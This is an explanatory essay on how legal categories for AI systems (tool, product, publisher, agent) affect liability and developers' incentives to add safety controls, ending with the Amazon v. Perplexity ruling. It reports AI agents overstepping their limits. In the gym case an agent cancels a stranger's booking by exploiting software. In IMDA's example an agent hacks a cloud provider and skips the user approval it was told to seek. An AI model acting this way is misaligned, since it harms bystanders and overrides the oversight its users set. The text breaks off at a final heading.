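# How legal categories for AI systems affect developers' incentives to build safely

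## What do "tool", "product", "publisher" and "agent" mean in law?

Most legal systems have no separate category for artificial intelligence. When an AI system causes harm, courts and legislators fit it into a category developed for other things, such as tools, products, publishers, or agents who sign contracts for an employer. The category determines who may have to pay and what the injured person must prove. It can also affect how companies build their systems, since a company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it.

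An invented incident shows how these categories differ. Lena asks her AI agent, a system that takes actions such as browsing and buying as well as producing text, to get her into a full fitness class. The agent breaks into the gym's booking system, cancels the place of a stranger called Tom and gives it to Lena. Tom, who has paid, learns at the door that he has no place.

Something close to this reportedly happened in Australia in 2026. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, a man who gave his name as Andrew asked his AI assistant to book his morning workouts, and it found a way to reserve classes months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent removed another customer from the list by exploiting booking software that did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it could not put the customer back. A notice from the Australian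 Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, classed the removal as an unintended action that the user had not explicitly approved (ASD, 2026). The story rests largely on Andrew's account, which some readers doubted because he works for a company that sells AI products.

### The people Tom could sue

Someone harmed by an AI agent usually cannot sue the agent itself. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most jurisdictions only a legal person can owe duties or pay damages. A legal person is a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises, and AI agents have no such status. An interviewee in the Harvard Gazette (2026) compared the problem to dog bites: if a pet Pomeranian bites you, you can sue its owner, but if a wolf bites you, there is nobody to sue. The categories "tool", "product", "publisher" and "agent" are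 different ways of identifying a person or company that can be held liable.

Tom has several candidates. The developer is the company that trained or built the agent. The deployer put the agent to use or offered it to others, here by selling Lena a subscription. Lena is the user. Real chains are often longer. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority convened, also lists suppliers of the software tools that agents use and suppliers of the platforms on which other companies assemble agents. A company or a private person may fill several roles. For example, Andrew ran his own setup of an agent program called OpenClaw, which arguably makes him a deployer as well as a user.

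Each of them has a different share of control, meaning the practical ability to direct, limit, update or stop the system. In IMDA's breakdown, the developer chooses the training data, runs safety evaluations and builds in guardrails, but has little idea what a particular user will ask for. The deployer decides what the agent may access and when a human must approve a step. Lena writes the instruction and can, in principle, watch what happens. So the people who know most about the task are least able to change the agent's underlying behavior, and much of the argument over liability concerns this mismatch.

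### What a claim has to prove

A contract claim requires an agreement. Tom has one with the gym, so he can probably get his fee back, depending on its terms. He has none with Lena, the deployer or the developer, and ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or incur obligations under it, a rule called privity. Lena's contract with the deployer can still shift a loss from the deployer to her. In the example IMDA's group discussed, the terms of use warned that the agent might take unexpected actions and left users responsible for them. Such a term does not remove Tom's right to sue, although the group thought a disclaimer might influence a court's view of what the deployer had taken responsibility for in the first place.

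Without a contract, Tom needs a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. For unintended harm, this usually means a claim in negligence, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes of English law. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and its elements are much the same across common-law countries.

- **Duty.** The defendant must have owed Tom a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming him. IMDA's group agreed that carelessness anywhere in the chain could foreseeably hurt outsiders, but some relationships looked too remote for a duty. A company that owed one to every stranger its agent might affect would owe it to the whole world. Against that, these companies mean their agents to operate at scale.
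- **Breach.** The defendant must have done less than a reasonable person in the same position. A developer might have to train the model to follow instructions, install guardrails against illegal acts and disclose the weaknesses that remain. For Lena, the group suggested the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". It doubted that such a user should have to watch the agent constantly.
- **Causation.** The breach must have caused the loss. Lena's wording, the model's training, the deployer's permissions and the hole in the gym's software may all have contributed, and Tom can see almost none of the evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is more hopeful in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*: when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances without access to the underlying data.
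- **Damage.** Tom must have suffered a loss that courts compensate. A class fee is small, and common-law courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss. If the agent had disabled a treadmill's safety stop and Tom had broken an ankle, he would be on firmer ground.

Foreseeability matters to both duty and damage. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated that kind of harm, even if nobody predicted the exact course of events. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer may never have imagined theft, but financial loss was an obvious risk of automated trading, and that is generally enough. Tom can similarly argue that nobody had to know about the flaw in the gym's software if they could have expected an agent told to get into a full class to interfere with another person's booking.

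The defendants would describe the harm more narrowly, as a break-in to somebody else's computer, which few people expect from a booking assistant. Whether they win may depend on how broadly the court defines the "kind" of harm, and the distinctions can be fine. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, concluded in a July 2026 legal statement on English law that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. Some members of the Singapore group answered such arguments by saying that everybody now knows AI agents behave unpredictably, and that whoever gives an agent more autonomy accepts the risk. This reply is attractive but imprecise, because knowing that something unexpected will happen is little help to a court unless it can name a type of harm.

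In IMDA's own test case, a user called Alice told her agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight and to ask her before doing anything sensitive. The agent could not reach the document that held her details, so it hacked the cloud company that stored it, causing an outage and exposing strangers' personal data. It wrote in its reasoning that it would normally have consulted Alice, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up. The group accepted that the harm could still have happened if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, the victims would then bear the loss themselves.

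Strict liability closes that gap because it does not require proof of carelessness. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage and, in a product claim, a defect. IMDA's group disagreed about extending it to AI agents. Supporters wanted to spare victims the work of tracing fault through opaque systems, and expected companies to respond with narrower products and better safeguards. Opponents objected that a company that had tested its agent thoroughly would pay the same as one that had not, and that users might become careless. Some members saw a parallel in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the English case in which a landowner was held liable without proof of fault after water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, but others did not want to class software as dangerous. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they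 see AI as socially useful.

### Tom's claim under each category

**Tool.** A tool has no legal standing, and courts treat its effects as the acts of the person using it. If Lena's AI agent were classed as a tool, Tom would sue Lena for his removal from the class. His case would be simple if she had told the agent to remove somebody, because her intention would be clear. But she only asked for a place, so Tom would have to show either that removing another customer was a fair reading of her request or that she was careless in giving the agent that much freedom.

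A **product** is a thing supplied to the market, whose maker is liable for harm caused by its defects. Tom would sue the developer, and perhaps the deployer as a seller, and would not need a contract with either. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) recounts how American courts dropped the contract requirement in the early twentieth century, when cars began to injure people who had never dealt with the manufacturer. Tom would need to show a defect, and American law recognizes three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode. A design defect makes the blueprint itself unreasonably dangerous. The third kind is a failure to warn of risks that are not obvious. Tom would probably attack the design, arguing that the agent should have had to stop for approval before it changed a stranger's booking.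 Most American courts would then weigh the design's benefits against its risks, which makes the claim much closer to negligence than the phrase "strict liability" suggests. The kind of loss Tom suffered is another obstacle, because product claims typically concern physical injury or damage to property.

A **service** is work done for a customer, and courts usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care. Sharkey traces the distinction between products and services to judges who did not want to impose strict liability on doctors, accountants and architects, whose work involves judgment. If the deployer is providing a booking service, as a human concierge would, Tom has to prove that the deployer was careless and that it owed a duty to people other than its own customer. The gym also provides a service, and it may be the easiest party for Tom to sue, because he is its customer and it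 ran a booking system that let one person cancel another's place.

**Publisher.** A publisher is responsible for a statement as its own, unlike a host, which carries other people's statements. Tom's story so far includes no statement about him, but suppose the agent had written to the gym that he was suspended for harassment. He could sue for defamation, but would have to show that the message was about him, reached someone else and damaged his reputation. He would also have to connect the company to the message. In English law, that can depend on whether the company took part in the publication or authorised it, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) discusses.

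A **legal agent** is someone authorised to act for another, the principal, whom the agent's acts can bind or make liable. An estate agent or a company's purchasing manager can be one. An AI agent is a kind of software, and marketing it as an "agent" does not make it a legal agent. It is doubtful whether a program can be one at all, since legal agents are ordinarily legal persons. If a court did apply the category by analogy, Tom would sue the principal, either Lena or the deployer, and the dispute would be about whether authority to get Lena into a full class included authority to cancel somebody else's place. He might also argue for vicarious liability, which makes someone liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer is for an employee's mistake, but this normally requires the wrongdoer to be a legal person.

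Scholars disagree about how much of agency law is worth borrowing. Kolt (2026) uses it to diagnose the problems with AI agents, but warns that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed. Desai and Riedl (2026) also start from agency law, but look to software engineering for solutions instead of applying rules for humans to programs. It can also be unclear whom an AI agent acts for. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a shopping agent that its developer has quietly configured to favour retailers who share revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an agent acting for one principal.

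**Legal person.** If legislators gave AI systems legal personality, Tom could sue the agent itself, but he would collect damages only if the agent had assets or insurance. So far, legal personality for AI exists only in proposals.

The table sets out the usual position. Details differ from country to country.

| Category | Who answers | What control the category assumes | What must be foreseeable | What duty the defendant owes |
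|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user, who may be a business | The user directs the tool and can stop it | In negligence, the kind of harm | Reasonable care in choosing, instructing and supervising it |
| Product | The maker, often with the sellers | The maker settles the design and safeguards before sale | Little for manufacturing defects; usually the risk itself for design and warnings | To supply a product without defects and to warn of hidden dangers |
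| Service | The provider | The provider directs the work as it goes on | The kind of harm | Reasonable care and skill |
| Publisher | Whoever issues the statement as its own | The publisher can choose or check what goes out | Often little; the statement's meaning and effect matter more | Not to publish unlawful statements, such as defamatory ones |
| Legal agent | The principal, and often the agent too | The principal grants authority and gives instructions | Often nothing; the scope of the authority or role matters more | The principal answers to outsiders; the agent owes the principal loyalty and obedience |
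| Legal person (proposed) | The AI system, from its own assets | The system governs its own conduct | Whatever the legislation specifies | Whatever the legislation specifies |

One system can fall into several of these categories at once, because courts decide only whether it counts as a product under a particular statute, or as an agent for the purpose of a particular claim. For example, PYMNTS reports that a US court let discrimination claims against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that its AI screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. That ruling does not settle whether the same software would count as a product if it leaked an applicant's data.

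Tom can therefore plead in the same lawsuit that the agent was Lena's tool and the developer's product. *Acting with AI* (2026) criticises the habit of treating those two as the only choices, so that either the user or the maker bears the whole loss, when tort law has long had ways of dividing it. One is joint and several liability. Where it applies, Tom could recover the whole sum from any liable defendant who has the money, and that defendant could then pursue the others for their shares.

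## How can a legal category change what a developer builds?

The company that built Lena's agent could have made it ask for approval before cancelling anyone's booking. An approval step costs money to design and test, and it irritates customers who bought an agent to save time and effort. Whether a profit-seeking company adds one depends partly on who pays for the harm the agent does. Economists have studied that question since the 1970s, mostly with cars, pollution and medicines in mind.

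Suppose a developer is building an agent that moves money for thousands of businesses, and can choose between two designs. The autonomous design acts without asking anyone. The controlled design has approval steps, narrower permissions and a reliable way to halt it, which together cost $2 million. A serious accident would cause $100 million of harm. The chance of one over the product's life is 5% with the autonomous design and 1% with the controlled design.

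Expected harm, the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost, is therefore $5 million for the autonomous design and $1 million for the controlled one. The controls cost another $2 million, which brings the controlled design's total to $3 million. Society is $2 million better off with the controlled design, whoever pays.

### The Hand test

A famous version of this calculation in American law comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew cast off a line in New York Harbor, and six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had left the evening before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

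In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals case in the Second Circuit, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a company had been careless in leaving its barge unattended. He weighed the probability that a barge will break loose (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand concluded that the company should have had somebody aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbor, so it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

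Economists usually compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. The controls in the example cost $2 million and prevent $4 million of expected harm, so a careful developer would add them. If they cost $4.5 million, a careful developer could leave them out.

Courts rarely have such precise figures. Hand did not decide whether a barge needed an attendant at night, and thought the custom of the harbor might settle the question. AI developers have less custom to point to because, as Axios notes, norms for reasonable safety practice are still emerging. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts look for the standard in the system's architecture and treat missing safeguards or a lack of human oversight as evidence that the developer took too little care.

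### The developer's own sum

The Hand test describes what is worthwhile for everyone together. A company deciding for itself looks at its expected liability, the probability of having to pay for harm multiplied by the amount payable. The two comparisons are:

- Adding control is **socially worthwhile** when its cost is below the fall in expected harm.
- Adding control is **privately worthwhile** when its cost is below the fall in the developer's expected liability.

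A legal category distorts design when controls reduce the developer's expected liability by a different amount than they reduce expected harm. The size of the gap also matters. Suppose controls would cut expected harm by $4 million but the developer's expected liability by only $3 million. The developer would still add them if they cost $2 million, but would leave them out if they cost $3.5 million, even though they would be worth having.

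### Strict liability and negligence

The standard comparison of the two main liability rules comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *h* is the harm. The social aim is to minimize *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for its own care and for every accident it causes, so its private costs are also *x + p(x)h*, and the choice that minimizes its costs also minimizes society's. The developer in the example faces costs of $5 million with the autonomous design and $3 million with the controlled one, so it chooses the controlled design.

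The developer also chooses control under negligence, if courts apply the Hand test correctly and treat omitting control as careless. The autonomous design still costs the developer $5 million, but the controlled design costs it only $2 million, because a careful developer owes no damages and the victims bear the remaining $1 million of expected harm.

Negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive to add control than the reduction in harm justifies, because adding it cuts expected liability by $5 million but expected harm by only $4 million. This does no damage as long as courts set the right standard. But if a court mistakenly required a safeguard that cost $4.5 million and prevented only $4 million of harm, the developer would install it anyway to avoid $5 million in expected liability. Shavell shows that injurers also tend to take too much care when they cannot predict how a court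 will assess their level of care.

Negligence and strict liability lead to different amounts of a risky activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains why, using taxis as an example. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers owe injured pedestrians nothing, so competition lowers fares to the cost of providing the ride. Passengers therefore take more rides than they would under strict liability, where fares include the expected cost of accidents, and the extra rides injure more pedestrians.

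The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose customers would gain $2.5 million from the controlled agent, after all its other production costs. Its controls and the remaining harm to strangers cost $3 million, so society would be better off without it. Under negligence, the developer bears only the $2 million cost of the controls, so it has a reason to sell the agent. Under strict liability, it has no such reason because it bears the full $3 million. A legal category can therefore affect how many agents are in use without changing their design.

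Negligence also does less to encourage precautions that courts cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. With AI, a judge can look at an approval screen, but would find it harder to tell whether the developer chose its training data well or should have tested for another month. A developer worried about negligence claims therefore has reason to spend on precautions a court can see. Under strict liability, it pays for accidents regardless of what it can prove about its care, so it has reason to take the hidden precautions too.

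This argument for strict liability has so far assumed that victims can't affect the risk. But the gym in Lena's story could have fixed its booking software, and a promise of full compensation would weaken its reason to do so. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim loses the claim. Shavell proves that even with this defence, no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. Careful pedestrians walk too much if drivers must pay for every accident, and drivers drive too much if they pay only when careless. The better rule therefore depends on whose activity it matters more to limit, and there seems little reason to limit the activity of someone like Tom, who only booked a class.

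Courts tend to reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is an error. If courts keep that requirement, strict liability will become harder to apply to AI agents as more people use them.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Neither rule does much good if it applies to the wrong party. The "cheapest cost avoider" is whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed around 1970. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned it into an alternative to the Hand test. A court would identify the party best placed to weigh the costs and benefits of a precaution and act on the result, and make that party bear the loss, rather than weigh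 the costs and benefits itself.

The developer is often the best party to hold responsible for harm caused by an AI agent. An article in Lawfare argues that developers can prevent or correct safety problems through their choices of training data, model design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through prices. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds that the operator's role tends to shrink as a model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than the operator. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, likewise find that autonomy shifts control from users to producers. They also note that autonomous systems' errors may be difficult to foresee. Greater autonomy can therefore strengthen the case for holding the developer responsible while also making its negligence harder to prove.

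Suppose instead that the user pays for the harm, as when a court treats the agent as the user's tool. The autonomous design then costs the developer nothing and the controlled one costs $2 million, so the developer leaves the controls out. The user would benefit from a safer agent but cannot retrain the model.

A 2026 proposal, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, holds that the party most capable of preventing harm should carry full responsibility, and assigns that responsibility to whoever deploys the model. This works well for a company that runs its own model, but less well for a business that downloads someone else's, since it would pay for behavior it did not train. The business could still refuse to use a dangerous model, which would put some pressure on the developer.

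Shavell points out that the idea of a cheapest cost avoider assumes one party could prevent the accident alone. If the developer and the deployer both need to take care, a court might divide liability between them, but under strict liability this weakens each party's incentive to do so. With half the liability, the developer in the example would pay $2.5 million for either design (for the controlled design, $2 million for the controls plus $0.5 million in expected liability). With any smaller share, the autonomous design would be cheaper. Negligence avoids this problem, at least in theory, because a party that is careless while everyone else is careful is liable for the whole loss.

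### Liability that follows control

Some rules make a company liable because it has control. Vicarious liability usually covers employees but not independent contractors, and which of the two a worker is depends largely on whether the business controls how they work. Arlen and MacLeod (2005) argue in *Beyond Master-Servant* that this discourages organisations from asserting direct control even when it would prevent harm efficiently, and encourages them to hire contractors who could not pay a court judgment.

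*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the employer test to AI and suggests that a deployer probably has enough control if it can configure, constrain and terminate the agent. This is a sensible way to find somebody to pay, but it could backfire badly as an incentive if a company can escape liability by giving up those powers. Under the same rule, the developer in the example would pay $2 million for the controls and face another $1 million in expected liability if it kept control, but would pay nothing if it gave control up. It would turn the controls down even if they were free, because having them raises its expected liability from zero to $1 million.

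The perverse result depends on courts considering only the control a company kept. If they also considered what control it could reasonably have kept, the company could not avoid liability by giving up control.

The table shows the developer's position under each rule, in millions of dollars. The fall in expected harm is 4 in every row.

| Rule | Cost of autonomous design | Cost of controlled design | Fall in expected liability from adding control | Developer's cheaper choice |
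|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 5 | 3 | 4 | Controlled |
| Negligence, where omitting control is careless | 5 | 2 | 5 | Controlled |
| The user pays | 0 | 2 | 0 | Autonomous |
| Liability only for those who keep control | 0 | 3 | −1 (a rise) | Autonomous |

### Unforeseeable harm and limited assets

The negligence row is based on the assumption that victims always win when the autonomous design causes an accident. They may lose, because a court might find the harm unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts this obstacle in claims against developers.

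Let *q* be the chance that a court finds the autonomous system's harm unforeseeable. The developer's expected liability for that design falls to $5 million × (1 − *q*), while the controlled design still costs it $2 million. The two are equal when *q* is 60%. Above that, the autonomous design costs the developer less, although it is exactly as dangerous as before. At 70%, for instance, it costs $1.5 million. More expensive controls lower the threshold. If they cost $3 million, it would be 40%.

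Shavell is sceptical of the usual justification for excusing unforeseeable harm, which is that nobody can take precautions against something they could not have expected. Courts may struggle to tell which accidents a company could have foreseen, and excusing the others gives the company less reason to look for risks. Any accident also looks very improbable if someone describes it in enough detail. A commenter on the no-fault proposal worried that a negligence rule can also make safety testing legally risky, because a company that finds a danger and releases the system anyway has created evidence against itself.

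Strict liability removes the dispute about foreseeability, but it cannot make a company pay money it does not have. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In the standard example, from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, and someone else bears the remaining $70,000.

Suppose the developer has assets of *A* million dollars, less than the $100 million of harm. Under strict liability its expected payment is 0.05*A* for the autonomous design, against 0.01*A* plus 2 for the controlled design. These are equal when *A* is 50, so a company with less than $50 million does better with autonomy. With $20 million, it would compare costs of $1 million and $2.2 million. (If the $2 million for controls came out of the same assets, the threshold would be $49.5 million.)

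Negligence works slightly better than strict liability when a developer's assets are limited. A careful developer avoids all liability, so it compares 0.05*A with 2, and autonomy is more profitable only if its assets are below $40 million. Shavell proves more generally that negligence still induces proper care at some asset levels too low for strict liability to do so. That advantage disappears if courts are likely to find the harm unforeseeable.

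A wealthy company may also be able to put a risky product into a subsidiary with little money. Readers of the no-fault proposal raised shell companies as an obvious way around it. Legislators can respond by requiring minimum assets or insurance, but Shavell considers asset requirements crude because they can exclude small firms whose activities are worth more than the harm they cause.

### What the model leaves out

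How much real companies respond to liability in this way is an empirical question. Even if a company did these calculations carefully, several other factors would change the results.

Customers may demand safety even when sellers face no liability. In Shavell's restaurant example, diners who know the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant avoid the dirty ones, so restaurants keep their kitchens clean. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so standards drop. Buyers of AI agents are probably closer to the second situation, unless good public testing lets them compare products. Customers also mostly consider their own interests. Lena got her place in the class, so she has little reason to switch products for Tom's sake.

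Reputation can also give a developer a reason to invest in safety, through the companies that buy its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes one provider selling access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. Accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or fines, while the provider bears none of that cost directly. The provider still invests in safety because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. The zero in the table's "user pays" row is therefore too pessimistic when the users are well-informed businesses. But the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry, because it captures only part of the benefit. Making the provider liable changes the results little, since it can recover the cost through higher fees. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors and counts accidents only as costs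 to the firms, so it leaves out harm to outsiders unless that harm also costs the firms money.

Contracts can shift losses towards technology companies as well as away from them. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that cloud companies routinely promise to cover certain losses that customers incur in low-risk uses. Ball suggests that AI systems could negotiate such terms for each commercial use of an agent. Under his proposal, developers that took part would get protection from tort claims, and the contracts could include compensation for people who aren't party to them. A reader objected that the terms an injured stranger would accept depend on what tort law would provide without a contract.

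Insurance can either preserve or weaken a company's incentive to be careful. If the insurer can see which precautions the company takes and sets the premium accordingly, the company pays for its risks in advance. If the insurer can't, an insured company has less reason to be careful. In Shavell's example, an insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has a safety device more easily than it can check how well the staff are trained. Insurers of AI agents might find permissions and approval steps easier to verify than the quality of a model's training. Companies with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 in assets who bought a $100,000 policy would spend seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

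The model also depends on every victim suing. Tom probably would not go to court over a class fee, and legal costs are high. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. If victims of the autonomous design sued and won only 40% of the time, the developer in the negligence case would be indifferent between the two designs. In principle, courts could correct for this by raising damages, so that a company held liable for one accident in four would pay four times the harm in that case.

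Some harms are too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard would cut the chance of that by four percentage points. The safeguard is worth $40 billion to society but at most $2 billion to the company, even under strict liability. Hyperdimensional adds that managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses instead of investing against them, and suggests collective insurance like that for nuclear power. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study a different response for semi-autonomous products such as self-driving cars. The law could charge a company more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents, because it can't make the company pay in full for an extreme loss. They find that this can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even where it discourages some research and development.

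## Who answers when an AI system counts as the user's tool?

If users alone pay for the harm an AI agent causes, its developer can save money by leaving out safety controls. Whether users alone pay depends partly on whose tool the law considers the agent to be. The most important ruling on this question so far is in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute about online shopping.

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet. It works much like Google Chrome but has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can search for goods, compare prices and place orders. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the dispute centred on the "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to disclose in this string that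 the Assistant was active, because Amazon could then have blocked the agent. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser".

Amazon had already tried a technical barrier. Its complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got round it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. Perplexity answered that Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security, according to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*.

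On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is in progress. She thought Amazon would probably prove that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The injunction barred Perplexity's agents from those accounts and, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold eight days later.

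### Who accessed Amazon's computers?

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and so obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. Its decision depended on the meaning of "accesses", which the Supreme Court had interpreted in 2021 as entering a computer system or a part of one.

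The judges first asked whether Perplexity's own machines had entered Amazon's. For the technical facts they relied on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and several allies. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) divides Comet into three components:

- The browser runs on the user's computer. It requests pages from Amazon and displays them.
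- The Assistant runs inside the browser. It reads the page on display and carries out actions there.
- Perplexity's AI systems run on the company's servers. They receive the user's request and information about the page, and work out what the Assistant should do next.

Only the browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's computers.

But someone can enter a system by using a tool, so the judges also asked whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's system through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and "whoever" covers both people and companies. The panel called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It held that the user accesses Amazon with the tool's help, and that Perplexity does not enter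 the system by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

The second half of that reasoning is more debatable. If the Assistant is a tool, someone else did the accessing, but not necessarily the user. The statute covers companies, so it would apply to Perplexity if Perplexity had been the one using the tool. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy that would support this view, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung added, according to Stockopedia. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the panel did not choose between these analogies.

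Earlier cases were of limited help. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but the court mostly discussed authorization and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a lower court found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers by passively collecting data Facebook had already sent to users. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but it also works through the user's browser.

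The CFAA creates crimes as well as civil claims, so the judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had illegally accessed Amazon's computers, the panel reasoned, its customers might be criminals for helping it, and Congress is unlikely to have wanted that. California's statute defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person did the accessing, so Amazon's claim under it failed too.

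### What the panel left open

The panel ruled only on Amazon's chances of success on the evidence available at that stage. It said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

It also described the Assistant as unable to "operate wholly independently", because it needs the user's direction as well as instructions from Perplexity. This reasoning would apply less well to a system that needed less direction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) interprets the opinion as leaving room for liability if an agent has more autonomy, the company exercises more control over it, or the company's servers contact the website directly. The opinion does not specify how much of any of these would be enough. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments alongside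 McCarthy that a provider may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor.

Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of 11 judges and disputed that users direct the Assistant. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's example of a user who types "order paper towels". Perplexity's system may then choose Amazon, present the user's stored login details and click through to the secured pages. Amazon argued that the user never decided to visit its store. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place.

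The dispute continues in the lower court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The panel's reasoning depends heavily on what those servers do, so Amazon may be able to revive the hacking claim if it can prove that they contacted Amazon's computers.

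### Amazon's case and EFF's

EFF mainly argues that Congress wrote the CFAA to stop people breaking into computers. Lawmakers worried about scenarios like that of the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager gets into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Somebody who builds a browser does not enter every site its users visit, and most Amazon product pages are open to anyone. EFF fears that a broader reading of the law would let large companies use criminal law to decide which tools people may use on their websites, and so suppress competing products. In a separate brief, summarised in Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading would discourage journalists and researchers who collect information with automated tools.

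Amazon says businesses should be able to set the terms on which powerful and fast-changing agents enter their secure systems. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. On this view, Perplexity needs Amazon's permission even when a customer has authorized it to act for them.

EFF has the better argument about the statute, mainly because criminal penalties for ordinary shoppers would be an absurd response to a commercial dispute. Amazon is more persuasive about who makes the decisions, because a person who asks for paper towels has barely directed the Assistant if Perplexity's model picks the shop, the brand and the button to press. A court could accept both arguments by rejecting the hacking claim and holding Perplexity responsible for those choices under another area of law.

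### What the ruling rewards

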